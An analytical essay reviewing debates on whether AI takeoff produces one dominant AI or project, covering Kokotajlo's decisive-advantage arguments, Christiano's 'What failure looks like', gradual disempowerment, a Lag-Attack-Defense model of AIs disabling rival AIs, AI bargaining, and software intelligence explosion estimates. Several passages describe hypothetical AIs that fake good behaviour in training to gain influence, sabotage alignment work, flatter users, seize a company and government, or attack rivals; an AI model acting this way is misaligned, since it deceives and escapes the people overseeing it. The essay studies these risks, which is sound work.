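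An actor that grows through trade can therefore outgrow the world only while it is small. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew much faster than the world economy in the late twentieth century, then slowed as their incomes approached those of rich countries. Tesla's revenue grew by an average of 50 percent a year for a decade, which was possible because it started with a tiny fraction of the car market.

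A leader could instead stop trading and keep every advantage to itself. Doing so is very hard for a country and nearly impossible for a car company, which needs other firms' parts and other people's money. An AI company that refuses to sell its technology gives up income, while its competitors spend theirs on chips and research, so it tends to fall behind them.

The argument depends on the assumption that the gains from each deal are split evenly. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might keep most of those gains and continue to outgrow its customers for much longer. The argument also matters less for a bloc with over half of world output, which, as Forethought argues, could do without the others.

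Christiano accepts something similar. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he would call that a coalition of states rather than a project. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano agreeing that "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and adding that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. So he and Davidson disagree more about whether a company could pull ahead than about whether a country could.

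### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture of a faster industrial revolution but argued that a single project or AI could still become able to take over the world. He put the chance of this happening in Christiano's scenario at 30 percent or more.

He starts with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and soon became obsolete themselves. In a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, he thinks only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer side. He also borrows Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He estimates that the Germany of 1939 would have had that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He concludes that at several points since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year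 technological lead over everyone else would have been enough to conquer the world.

He then adjusts for faster progress. Change that used to take 30 years would take three if progress were 10 times faster, and 0.3 if it were 100 times faster, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be decisive. Leads of this size are fairly common in technology. The remaining question is whether a project could keep one for the few years that takeoff lasts.

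Kokotajlo thought a project could extend its lead by hoarding ideas. In his model, each project can use its own secret ideas and everything that others have published. The project with the most secret ideas therefore has the most to work with, so it makes new discoveries slightly faster than its nearest rival and its hoard grows. It doesn't need to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can also use what the rest of the world publishes.

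The model holds only if secrets don't leak. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thinks a company can keep secrets better than an economy can, and it would only have to do so for a few years. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Hoarding also costs money. Kokotajlo pointed out that the AI company DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept funding it. A government could go further and fund a secret project by taxing an economy that was booming because of publicly available AI.

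Rapid growth makes private funding less reliable, though. If the economy doubled every year, a backer whose wealth stayed the same would have an eighth of its former wealth relative to the economy after three years. A backer would have to share in the growth to keep up, and hoarding makes that harder.

Rivals could also pool their research and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo replied that research is harder to pool than trade is, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage.

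The historical step has problems too. Commenters doubted that the Germany of 1939 could have fought for long in 1910, because nobody then could have supplied its army with enough fuel and steel. Kokotajlo's 30-year figure is also for great powers, which start with a substantial share of the world's resources. A project's budget of a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of world output and would have to double almost 17 times to match it.

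### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a more basic error, which by his account none of the commenters had caught. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in clock time. If a rival gains 30 ideas a year, a project that is 90 ideas ahead has a lead of three years. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas are a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 900 ideas ahead.

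The historical argument has the same problem. The 30-year lead that was once enough for conquest amounts to 900 ideas at 30 ideas a year, and the three-year lead that should now be enough also amounts to 900 at 300 a year. Faster progress has shortened the lead in years but not reduced the number of secret ideas that conquest takes, so a project that starts with 90 still needs ten times as many. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

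Hoarding would solve this only if the leader made most of its own progress. In Kokotajlo's comparison with two identical cars on a ramp, the first car stays three seconds ahead because each accelerates under its own power. But if 90 percent of a leader's new ideas came from public sources, it would be as if 90 percent of the first car's acceleration came from a wind that pushed both cars equally. At 10 metres per second, a 30-metre gap is a three-second lead. If the wind pushes both cars up to 100 metres per second and the gap grows to 40 metres, the lead shrinks to 0.4 seconds.

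Suppose the rival gains 300 ideas a year, all public, while the leader gains the same 300 and another 33 of its own. After three years the leader is 190 ideas ahead, up from 90, but the rival now gains that many in less than eight months. At that pace the leader would need 24 years to get three years ahead again.

Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive and that such leads are common, but he no longer thinks a typical project could keep one unless the takeoff is unevenly distributed. He thinks a company could probably keep such a lead if 30 percent of the strategically relevant research took place inside it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

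By the same arithmetic, 30 percent seems to be a borderline figure. If everyone else published everything, the company would gain 429 ideas a year against its rival's 300, and would rebuild a three-year lead in a little over six years instead of 24. This estimate assumes that progress does not speed up again in the meantime. It leaves out any boost the company's secret ideas give to its own research, and it leaves out leaks and independent rediscoveries, which would help the rival.

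Kokotajlo also answers Christiano's distinction between companies and countries by arguing that small groups often gain control of large ones. He pictures a company's AIs taking over the company, which then takes over the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than through war. The trade argument gives little reason to rule this out, because the company doesn't have to outgrow anyone.

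### Losing control without a frontrunner

By the time he wrote his correction, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible disaster was one Christiano himself had described. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about a world in which people use AI almost everywhere but have not learned to build systems that reliably try to do what their users want. In this world the follower is humanity as a whole, and no single AI has to be far ahead of the others.

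In the first half of Christiano's story, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure than goals they can't. For example, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and trial and error will find whichever lowers the figure most. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are affecting the world. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which also favors measurable goals. A country that slows its use of AI quickly falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

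The second half of Christiano's account ends in a sudden loss of control. Training might produce some AIs that want influence, because behaving well during training is a good way to get it. They make themselves useful for years, and people come to depend on them. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems fail, the disruption makes others fail, and the AIs that want influence no longer have any reason to cooperate. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which generals issue an order one day and find that it isn't carried out.

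A takeover can be sudden even if AI's share of power rises gradually. In the second half of Christiano's story, people lose control quickly even though the AIs gain influence slowly, and the growth curves alone would give little warning of when. The story applies only to takeoffs slow enough for AI to spread widely. In a fast enough takeoff, he expects the same problems to arise inside a single laboratory.

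The usual reply to the whimper scenario is that people would have time to fix it. Davidson argues this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is mainly about a later version of the idea. He expects people to understand a slow problem much better once it has started, and to have powerful AI to help. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned (slightly at odds with what people want) for long enough, because millions of AIs would work on the problem for years at more than 100 times human speed. Honest AIs would probably make progress. If the AIs were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AIs that seek power.

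This is a better answer to the whimper scenario than to the bang scenario. An AI that seeks influence will pass tests of good behaviour, so people may learn very little just by having more time. Christiano adds that people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and only that might persuade them to make a larger change.

The later version of the case, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), argues that humans could lose control even if no AI sought power. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people to function. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. If AIs did the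 work, generated the profits that governments tax, staffed the security forces and spread the ideas, this dependence on people would weaken.

Countries that live on oil revenue suggest what might follow, since governments that don't need their citizens' taxes tend to listen to those citizens less. The obvious remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Keeping humans in charge would also make companies and countries lose ground to those that didn't.

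Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy. In the growth model, if human wealth grew at 3 percent a year and the resources under AI control at 13 percent, AI's share of the total would rise from 1 to 50 percent in about 50 years. People would be more than four times as rich as when they started, so they might well regard those years as a success.

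Davidson mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues do not explain why AIs would end up owning anything. Humans will stop earning wages, but some will still own the companies, the computers and the land, and aligned AIs could invest on their behalf. If AIs did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. He agrees that most people could lose their influence, but he thinks power would then pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials, who would have truthful AI advisers and good reason to cooperate before they too lost control. He guesses that a loss of power by all humans, with alignment solved, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

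Ownership may be a weaker defence than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson himself found one version of the story more convincing than he had expected. In it, hundreds of firms compete to sell AIs that flatter their users, and people gradually come to accept AIs spending resources on their own goals. Those who object launch fewer AI companies, so their share shrinks. No AI has to seize anything, but the scenario requires somewhat misaligned AIs and a public that prefers not to know.

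The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes things worse and almost none that counteracts it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and the expectation of powerful AI could similarly set off strikes, political movements or conflict before the AI exists. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to defeat it, because a country that gives up AI falls behind those that keep it. That is a good reason to doubt that one country could resist by abstaining, but it is less persuasive if many countries act together or if a country that is falling behind uses force.

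## The case that attack and defence times matter more than growth

Bostrom and Christiano disagree about how far one AI could get ahead of the rest, but both think the size of its lead matters. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask instead whether the leader could disable its rivals before they could protect themselves. In their draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the speed of takeoff does not affect the answer.

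They wrote the paper during a 2023 fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, and it seems to have remained a draft. The center's page *Cameron Kirk-Giannini* lists a journal for another paper by the pair but not for this one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein care about the number of surviving AIs because they think several would be safer for people than one. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, but about a tenth of the AIs in a large population would. With ten AIs, the chance that at least one shares human values is 65 percent if their chances are independent. They may not be, since developers who use similar methods could all fail in the same way. A commenter on *The Polarity Problem* thought one friendly AI in ten was too optimistic. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could become casualties of a long war among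 AIs.

### Four lengths of time

Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four quantities, all of them durations:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals freely and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff, so it is the leader's clock-time lead.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
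- Defence time (DT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

In this argument, an attack permanently disempowers any target that has not completed a defence, and always fails against a target that has. Takeoff has a narrower meaning than in the rest of the debate. It ends as soon as the AI is able to fight, which can be before the AI becomes superintelligent.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader's attack comes at TT + AT. The follower starts later by LT, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

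TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

AT < LT + DT

Suppose the follower is 15 days behind the leader, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the follower's defence is ready on day 28 and the attack comes on day 40. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, the defence is ready on day 1,018 and the attack comes on day 1,030. The follower has 12 days to spare either way. It also doesn't matter whether the AIs improved steadily or made most of their progress at the end, because the model only includes the date on which each takeoff finishes.

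The rule favours the leader, which starts first. If defence takes at least as long as attack, the leader wins however short its lead. It also wins if its lead is longer than the attack time, because the attack then comes before the follower has finished takeoff.

### What the rule predicts

Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe each duration by a bell curve. The leader wins if the margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero. The margin's mean is the mean of LT plus the mean of DT minus the mean of AT. If the three durations vary independently, the margin's standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. The table gives values as mean ± standard deviation, in days or any other unit.

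| Case | Lag | Attack | Defence | Margin | Chance of one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | Nearly 100% |
| Short lead, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | About 0.3% |

With the long lead, the follower survives only if the margin is 17 standard deviations below its mean, which is practically impossible. With the short lead, the leader wins only if the margin is about 2.75 standard deviations above its mean, which happens about three times in a thousand.

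These answers are so close to certain mainly because the inputs are assumed to have little uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the slow attack time were 15 days instead of 3, the chance of a single winner would be 22 percent. Estimates of how long one AI would need to permanently disable another should probably be at least that uncertain.

A rougher method requires only a guess about which durations are longer than others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days. This person thinks there is a 91 percent chance that the lag is longer than the attack time, and a further 1 percent chance that the lag is no longer than the attack time but defence takes longer than attack. The leader wins in all these cases, so the chance of a single winner is at least 92 percent.

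They argue provisionally, from computer security, that attacks would be quicker than defences. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each have time to find one at random, there is only a 1 percent chance that the defender will have fixed the flaw the attacker found. With enough effort the defender can find nearly all the flaws, so the advantage may shift to defence as both sides invest more. This is decent evidence about break-ins, but an attack in the model has to disable an AI for good, including any copies and backups, which could take much longer than breaking in.

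### When the AIs weigh the risks

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein first assume that the leader attacks as soon as it can, then let each AI weigh its possible gains and losses. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the follower alone is worth 20, and a failed attack is worth 0. The leader should then attack if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If retaliation made a failed attack worth −700, the threshold would rise to 90 percent. It would also be 90 percent if a failed attack were still worth 0 but leaving the follower alone were worth 90.

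Developers might be able to influence both how much an AI would lose from a failed attack and how much it would gain from a successful one. AIs that were good at different things would gain from trading with each other, and a failed attack would put that trade at risk. An AI that cared little about the distant future would gain less from getting rid of its rivals. But if a failed attack is no worse for an AI than not attacking, any chance of success is enough to make attacking worthwhile.

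The follower has an easier choice. Losing is about equally bad for it whether or not it tried to defend itself, so if a defence takes few resources, it should build one whenever it has any chance of finishing in time.

The follower could attack instead, but it would succeed only if AT + LT were less than the leader's defence time. With the short lead in the table, AT + LT is 45 days and the leader's defence time is 3. The follower would also have no defence while it prepared its attack. The leader could defend rather than attack, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it probably wouldn't, because they rate a failed attack about as highly as a successful defence. That rating is plausible only if retaliation is mild, and their model may understate retaliation because it ends after one exchange. If the conflict continued, a leader that had spent its time on a failed attack might face a counterattack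 with no defence ready. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that where defence is easier than offence, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first.

An AI might also not know whether it is ahead. Suppose two AIs are six months apart, an attack takes three months and a defence takes one. An AI that knows it is ahead can win, because its attack will be ready in three months and its rival's defence in seven. An AI that knows it is behind can't beat a rival that defends itself, because its attack will be ready in nine months and the rival's defence in one. An AI that thinks both equally likely has at best an even chance of winning, and if it is behind, the leader might destroy it while it prepares its attack. Uncertainty therefore makes attacking less attractive and defending more so. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs unsure of their position and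 of their rivals' abilities.

More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to beat them all. If it has a 90 percent chance against each, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all ten is 35 percent. It would have to divide its resources among ten attacks, so each would take longer. But if the ten AIs run on similar software, one flaw could expose them all, and the leader's chance of beating them all might stay close to 90 percent.

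Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore see an advantage in having many different kinds of AI, though they are not sure it would make people safer overall. The same alignment method might not work for such different systems. More projects would also make it harder for people to agree never to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable those that exist.

### Why the AIs might not make a deal

All of this assumes that the AIs would fight rather than bargain, which is a strange assumption when fighting wastes resources. Suppose two AIs are competing for resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 in the fighting whoever won. Fighting is worth 40 to each of them on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each side more than 40. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fail to agree on such a split.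 One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is that neither side can trust the other to keep its word.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both problems would affect AIs. If the follower hands over resources in return for peace, the leader can still gain by attacking later, and will have more resources to attack with. They also expect the leader's chance of winning a war to stay the same or rise over time, as long as capability grows at least linearly.

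That is true if the chance depends on the difference in capability, but not if it depends on the ratio, because the ratio falls over time when growth is only linear. So even this argument against bargaining relies on an assumption about the shape of growth.

A deal might still be possible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that a leader with a lot to gain from trade could have reason to keep its promises, and that developers could design AIs to be truthful and keep their bargains. Their advice to keep AIs ignorant of each other's strength would then make less sense, because better information helps the two sides reach a deal.

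A commenter on *The Polarity Problem* suggested that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break. Several AIs bound by such agreements would behave much like a single AI whose goals were a compromise between theirs. The blog post *Freeing Thucydides* (2026) develops a similar idea, in which rival powers give control of their weapons to an AI that enforces their agreement. They could train this AI together, or inspect each other's systems, to check that it was trustworthy. The post concedes that faster change usually makes promises harder to rely on, but argues that it also gives everyone more reason to settle. The rivals would have to agree on terms before any one of them gained a decisive advantage, though.

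Unbreakable promises may not be enough to prevent conflict. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), AIs can end up fighting even though they can make fully credible commitments and have no private information. One might commit to taking at least half of a resource while the other commits to taking 70 percent, before either knows of the other's commitment. Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments could avoid some of these clashes. But *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that existing schemes of this kind require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. An AI that feared an attack would be especially reluctant to reveal its source code, since this could show a rival where to strike.

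### How growth gets back into the model

Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff with a six-month lead is a good test of the claim that growth doesn't matter. If takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, the frontrunner gets there in month 12 and its rival in month 18. Under the rule, the frontrunner wins if its attack takes less than six months plus the rival's defence time. Bostrom expects the frontrunner to win because most of the growth comes near the end, which leaves the rival far behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the growth curve doesn't change the lag or the time an attack or defence takes.

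The two accounts give different answers if attacks are slow. Suppose an attack takes ten months and a defence takes one. The attack would come in month 22, but the rival's defence would be ready in month 19, so the model predicts that the rival survives. Bostrom could answer that a strong superintelligence wouldn't need ten months to disable a project that still depended on human engineers. That seems right, but it is an objection to treating attack time as fixed rather than to the rule itself.

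Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein agree that AIs which are more advanced when they finish takeoff would attack and defend faster. But this means growth can affect the outcome. The rule is equivalent to AT − DT < LT, so an attack can take longer than a defence and still succeed if the difference is less than the lag. If more capable AIs attack and defend twice as fast, that difference halves, while the lag stays the same because it dates from before takeoff. With the short lead in the table, attack time would fall from 30 days to 15 and defence time from 3 to 1.5. If their standard deviations also halved, the chance of a single winner would rise from 0.3 to 67 percent.

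The same arithmetic supports their proposal to limit the resources available to AIs. In their example, the lag is 51, an attack takes 100 and a defence takes 50, so the leader narrowly wins because its attack finishes at 100 and the follower's defence at 101. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50 percent longer, the attack finishes at 150 and the defence at 126, so the follower survives.

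Takeoff time also cancels out only if both takeoffs are equally long. Suppose the follower's takes 15 percent longer than the leader's, perhaps because its developers work harder to make it safe. With the short lead in the table, the follower had 12 days to spare. If the leader's takeoff lasts 10 days, the follower is delayed by a day and a half and survives. If it lasts 100 days, the follower is delayed by 15 days and is too late, so the slower takeoff produces a single winner.

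The model's biggest simplification is that relative power has no effect on whether an attack works. Once the follower has completed its defence, even a leader a thousand times as powerful can do nothing to it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) takes the more usual view that dominance depends on the gap in capability. It argues that although the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, the gap between them was too small to make the United States dominant.

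Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of takeoff does matter if the chance of success depends on relative power, as it does in many economic models of conflict. They leave open which assumption is better. One commenter on their draft expected more realistic models to favour the leader, which could use its information and resources in many ways besides a single attack or defence.

More narrowly, two takeoffs of very different lengths will end the same way if they produce the same lag, attack time and defence time, and if power matters only through those times. Anyone who thinks a fast takeoff favours a single winner should therefore explain which of these times it changes, or why raw power would overcome a defence.

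Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think the model fits a conflict between AI and humanity. Humans have no takeoff, so there is no lag to measure. The all-or-nothing attack also comes from computer security, whereas disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies Fearon's approach to this conflict, for AIs about as powerful as people. Goldstein argues that rapid or sudden gains in AI capability would make war more likely, because any deal that reflected the current balance of power would soon be out of date. One of his proposals is to cap increases in AI capabilities.

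## Whether growth speeds up as an AI gains power

Bostrom's case for a single winner and Goldstein's fear that progress will outrun any deal both depend on how fast AI improves. But a head start leads to an ever larger power ratio only if improvement keeps speeding up. This is most likely to happen in AI research, because an AI that does research can help make the next AI better at research.

### The condition for acceleration

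In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI systems do all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Progress then has to come from software, meaning algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. They ask whether software improvements alone could make progress keep accelerating.

In their simplest example, an AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to make the software twice as efficient. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AIs. But good ideas get harder to find. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month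 and a half and the third just over a month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into eight months.

Progress speeds up if each doubling of software capability takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, since twice as many AIs are writing them. Eth and Davidson generalize this with a measure called the returns to research, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. A new ability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

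Growth economics leads to the same condition. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work when many people do research at once. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. Davidson and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI by treating *A* as the efficiency of AI software. If AIs do the research, the amount of research labour is the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting C·A for *L* gives

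dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With *C* fixed, this has the same form as dP/dt = k·P^(1+e), with *e* = λ − β. Growth is superexponential if λ is greater than β, which is again the condition that the returns to research, λ/β, exceed 1.

High returns to research cause growth to accelerate only if the technology itself does the research that improves it. Davidson once estimated that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research. This didn't lead to explosive growth, because better chips did not create more chip engineers.

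### Estimates of the returns

Nobody has yet measured the returns for an all-AI workforce, so Eth and Davidson use data on human research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Most of their figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which used the number of people publishing in a field as a rough measure of effort.

| Field | Estimated returns | Limits as a guide to AI research |
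|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) | Covers the cost of training a system, not of running it |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Covers how much data a system needs, not how much computing |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Doesn't typically use deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | The programs didn't use deep learning |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Don't typically use deep learning |
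| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Divides 28% yearly efficiency growth by a rough 7% growth in programmers |

Most of these are above 1, but the range for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant field in the table, extends below 1. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the returns for language models are at least as high as for image recognition.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. Developers' improvements after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, which might double the returns. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double them again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. With returns of 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and with returns of 2 it would take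 71 percent as long. The range therefore includes both progress that soon slows down and an explosion. They put the chance of an explosion at 30 to 60 percent if chips stay fixed and nobody deliberately prevents it.

The underlying data are also shaky. An Epoch AI review of software progress finds that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold. But relaxing the statistical assumptions behind some of these estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten.

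### Whether AI researchers would run short of chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers learn from experiments, and experiments need chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might have plenty of ideas but be unable to test most of them. Past software progress may have depended on growth in computing power as much as on human researchers.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could catch errors before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing, such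 as better instructions and tools for existing models.

These replies make a complete standstill unlikely, but they don't show that returns would stay above 1. More efficient experiments help little if a useful one has to be nearly as large as the best existing system, because the best systems keep getting larger. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this problem in a note.

Growing computing power may also have inflated the estimates. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If a company discovers such an algorithm and then buys far more chips, the algorithm looks like a bigger advance than it would have been with the old chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, before computing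 power has grown much.

He gives an example with invented numbers. A company's 2026 model uses three times the computing power of its 2025 model, and matching its performance with the 2025 algorithms would take ten times the computing power of the 2025 model. The new algorithms therefore seem 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead used them to train a model with the 2025 amount of computing power, they might turn out to be only 2.5 times as efficient. The estimated growth rate of efficiency would then fall by about a quarter. This modest correction would lower an estimate of 1.4 to about 1.1, and a slightly larger one would take it below the threshold of 1.

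### What faster doublings do to a lead

AI research could speed up greatly without meeting the condition for an explosion. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. This is roughly midway between an eight-month estimate that leaves out some gains and a four-month estimate that includes falling hardware costs. Once AI does all the research, they think the doubling time might drop to one or two months simply because there would be so many more researchers. In 2025, the computing power used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years.

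After that drop, a developer with a six-month lead would be 8 to 64 times as capable as its follower, rather than twice as capable, provided that each developer speeds up only when its own AI is good enough. The follower then stays six months behind. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because both can hire the same AI researchers, the leader stays twice as capable and its lead shrinks to one or two months.

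After this initial speed-up, the returns to research determine whether the ratio rises or falls. Suppose the leader is one month ahead and each developer's first doubling after automation takes a month. When the follower automates its research, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. With returns of 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the leader is 3.8 times as capable as the follower two months after the leader automates, and more than 14 times as capable two weeks later. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the ratio falls to 1.7 two months after the leader automates and 1.2 after a year.

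Even a fizzle could begin with rapid progress. With returns of 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to recent annual progress from software and hardware together. If the first doubling took three days and returns were 0.9, the first year would bring 30 doublings, or about five years of progress at the recent rate, and the second year would bring only about a year and a half's worth. A leader might therefore have its largest advantage soon after automating its research.

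### How short a round of improvement can get

Equations like these treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. An AI helps design its successor, which can start on the next design only after the developer has trained it. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He compares the process to audio feedback, where a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because sound takes that long to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone.

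Capability can't reach infinity by a finite date if every round of improvement takes the same time, however large the gain from each round. If a round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and their gains add up without limit. Rounds of a year, half a year, a quarter and so on would all fit into two years, but rounds of a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on would not fit into any finite period, because their total length grows without limit. Yudkowsky's imaginary chip designers could reach infinite speed in 36 months only because each round took half as long as the last.

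Ord doubts that rounds could keep getting shorter like this. An AI can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening training, at least for a while. A developer whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could use part of the gain to train three times as fast and the rest to train a system with ten times the effective computing power. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75 percent as long as the last. But a developer that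 uses efficiency gains to save time can't use the same gains to make the AI more capable, so progress would speed up less than the returns alone imply. Davidson's toy model suggests that the need to retrain would make the path from automated research to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

Once rounds cannot get any shorter, the leader's ratio depends on how much each round improves capability. If every round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential and the ratio stops rising. If each round adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear and the ratio falls towards 1.

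The ratio can also keep rising even if capability never becomes infinite in finite time. In another of Ord's examples, AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If this continued, capability would grow as exp(0.05t²), with *t* in months. A leader six months ahead would be 6 times as capable as its rival after six months and about 220 times as capable after a year.

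Growth in rounds also means that a lead shorter than one round exists only part of the time. If each round takes three months and the follower is one month behind, the leader is a full generation ahead for one month of each round and level with the follower for the other two. To exploit its advantage, the leader would have to act within that month or wait for the next round.

### Ceilings and factories

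Capability presumably has some ceiling for a given amount of hardware, and a leader loses its advantage if its rival later reaches the same ceiling. But Ord lists several possible ceilings, and they needn't be the same for both sides. If the limit is on how much intelligence each chip can produce, a leader with three times as many chips could stay ahead after its software stops improving. Progress might also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that began the process, and a follower that started later with a better system could then overtake the leader.

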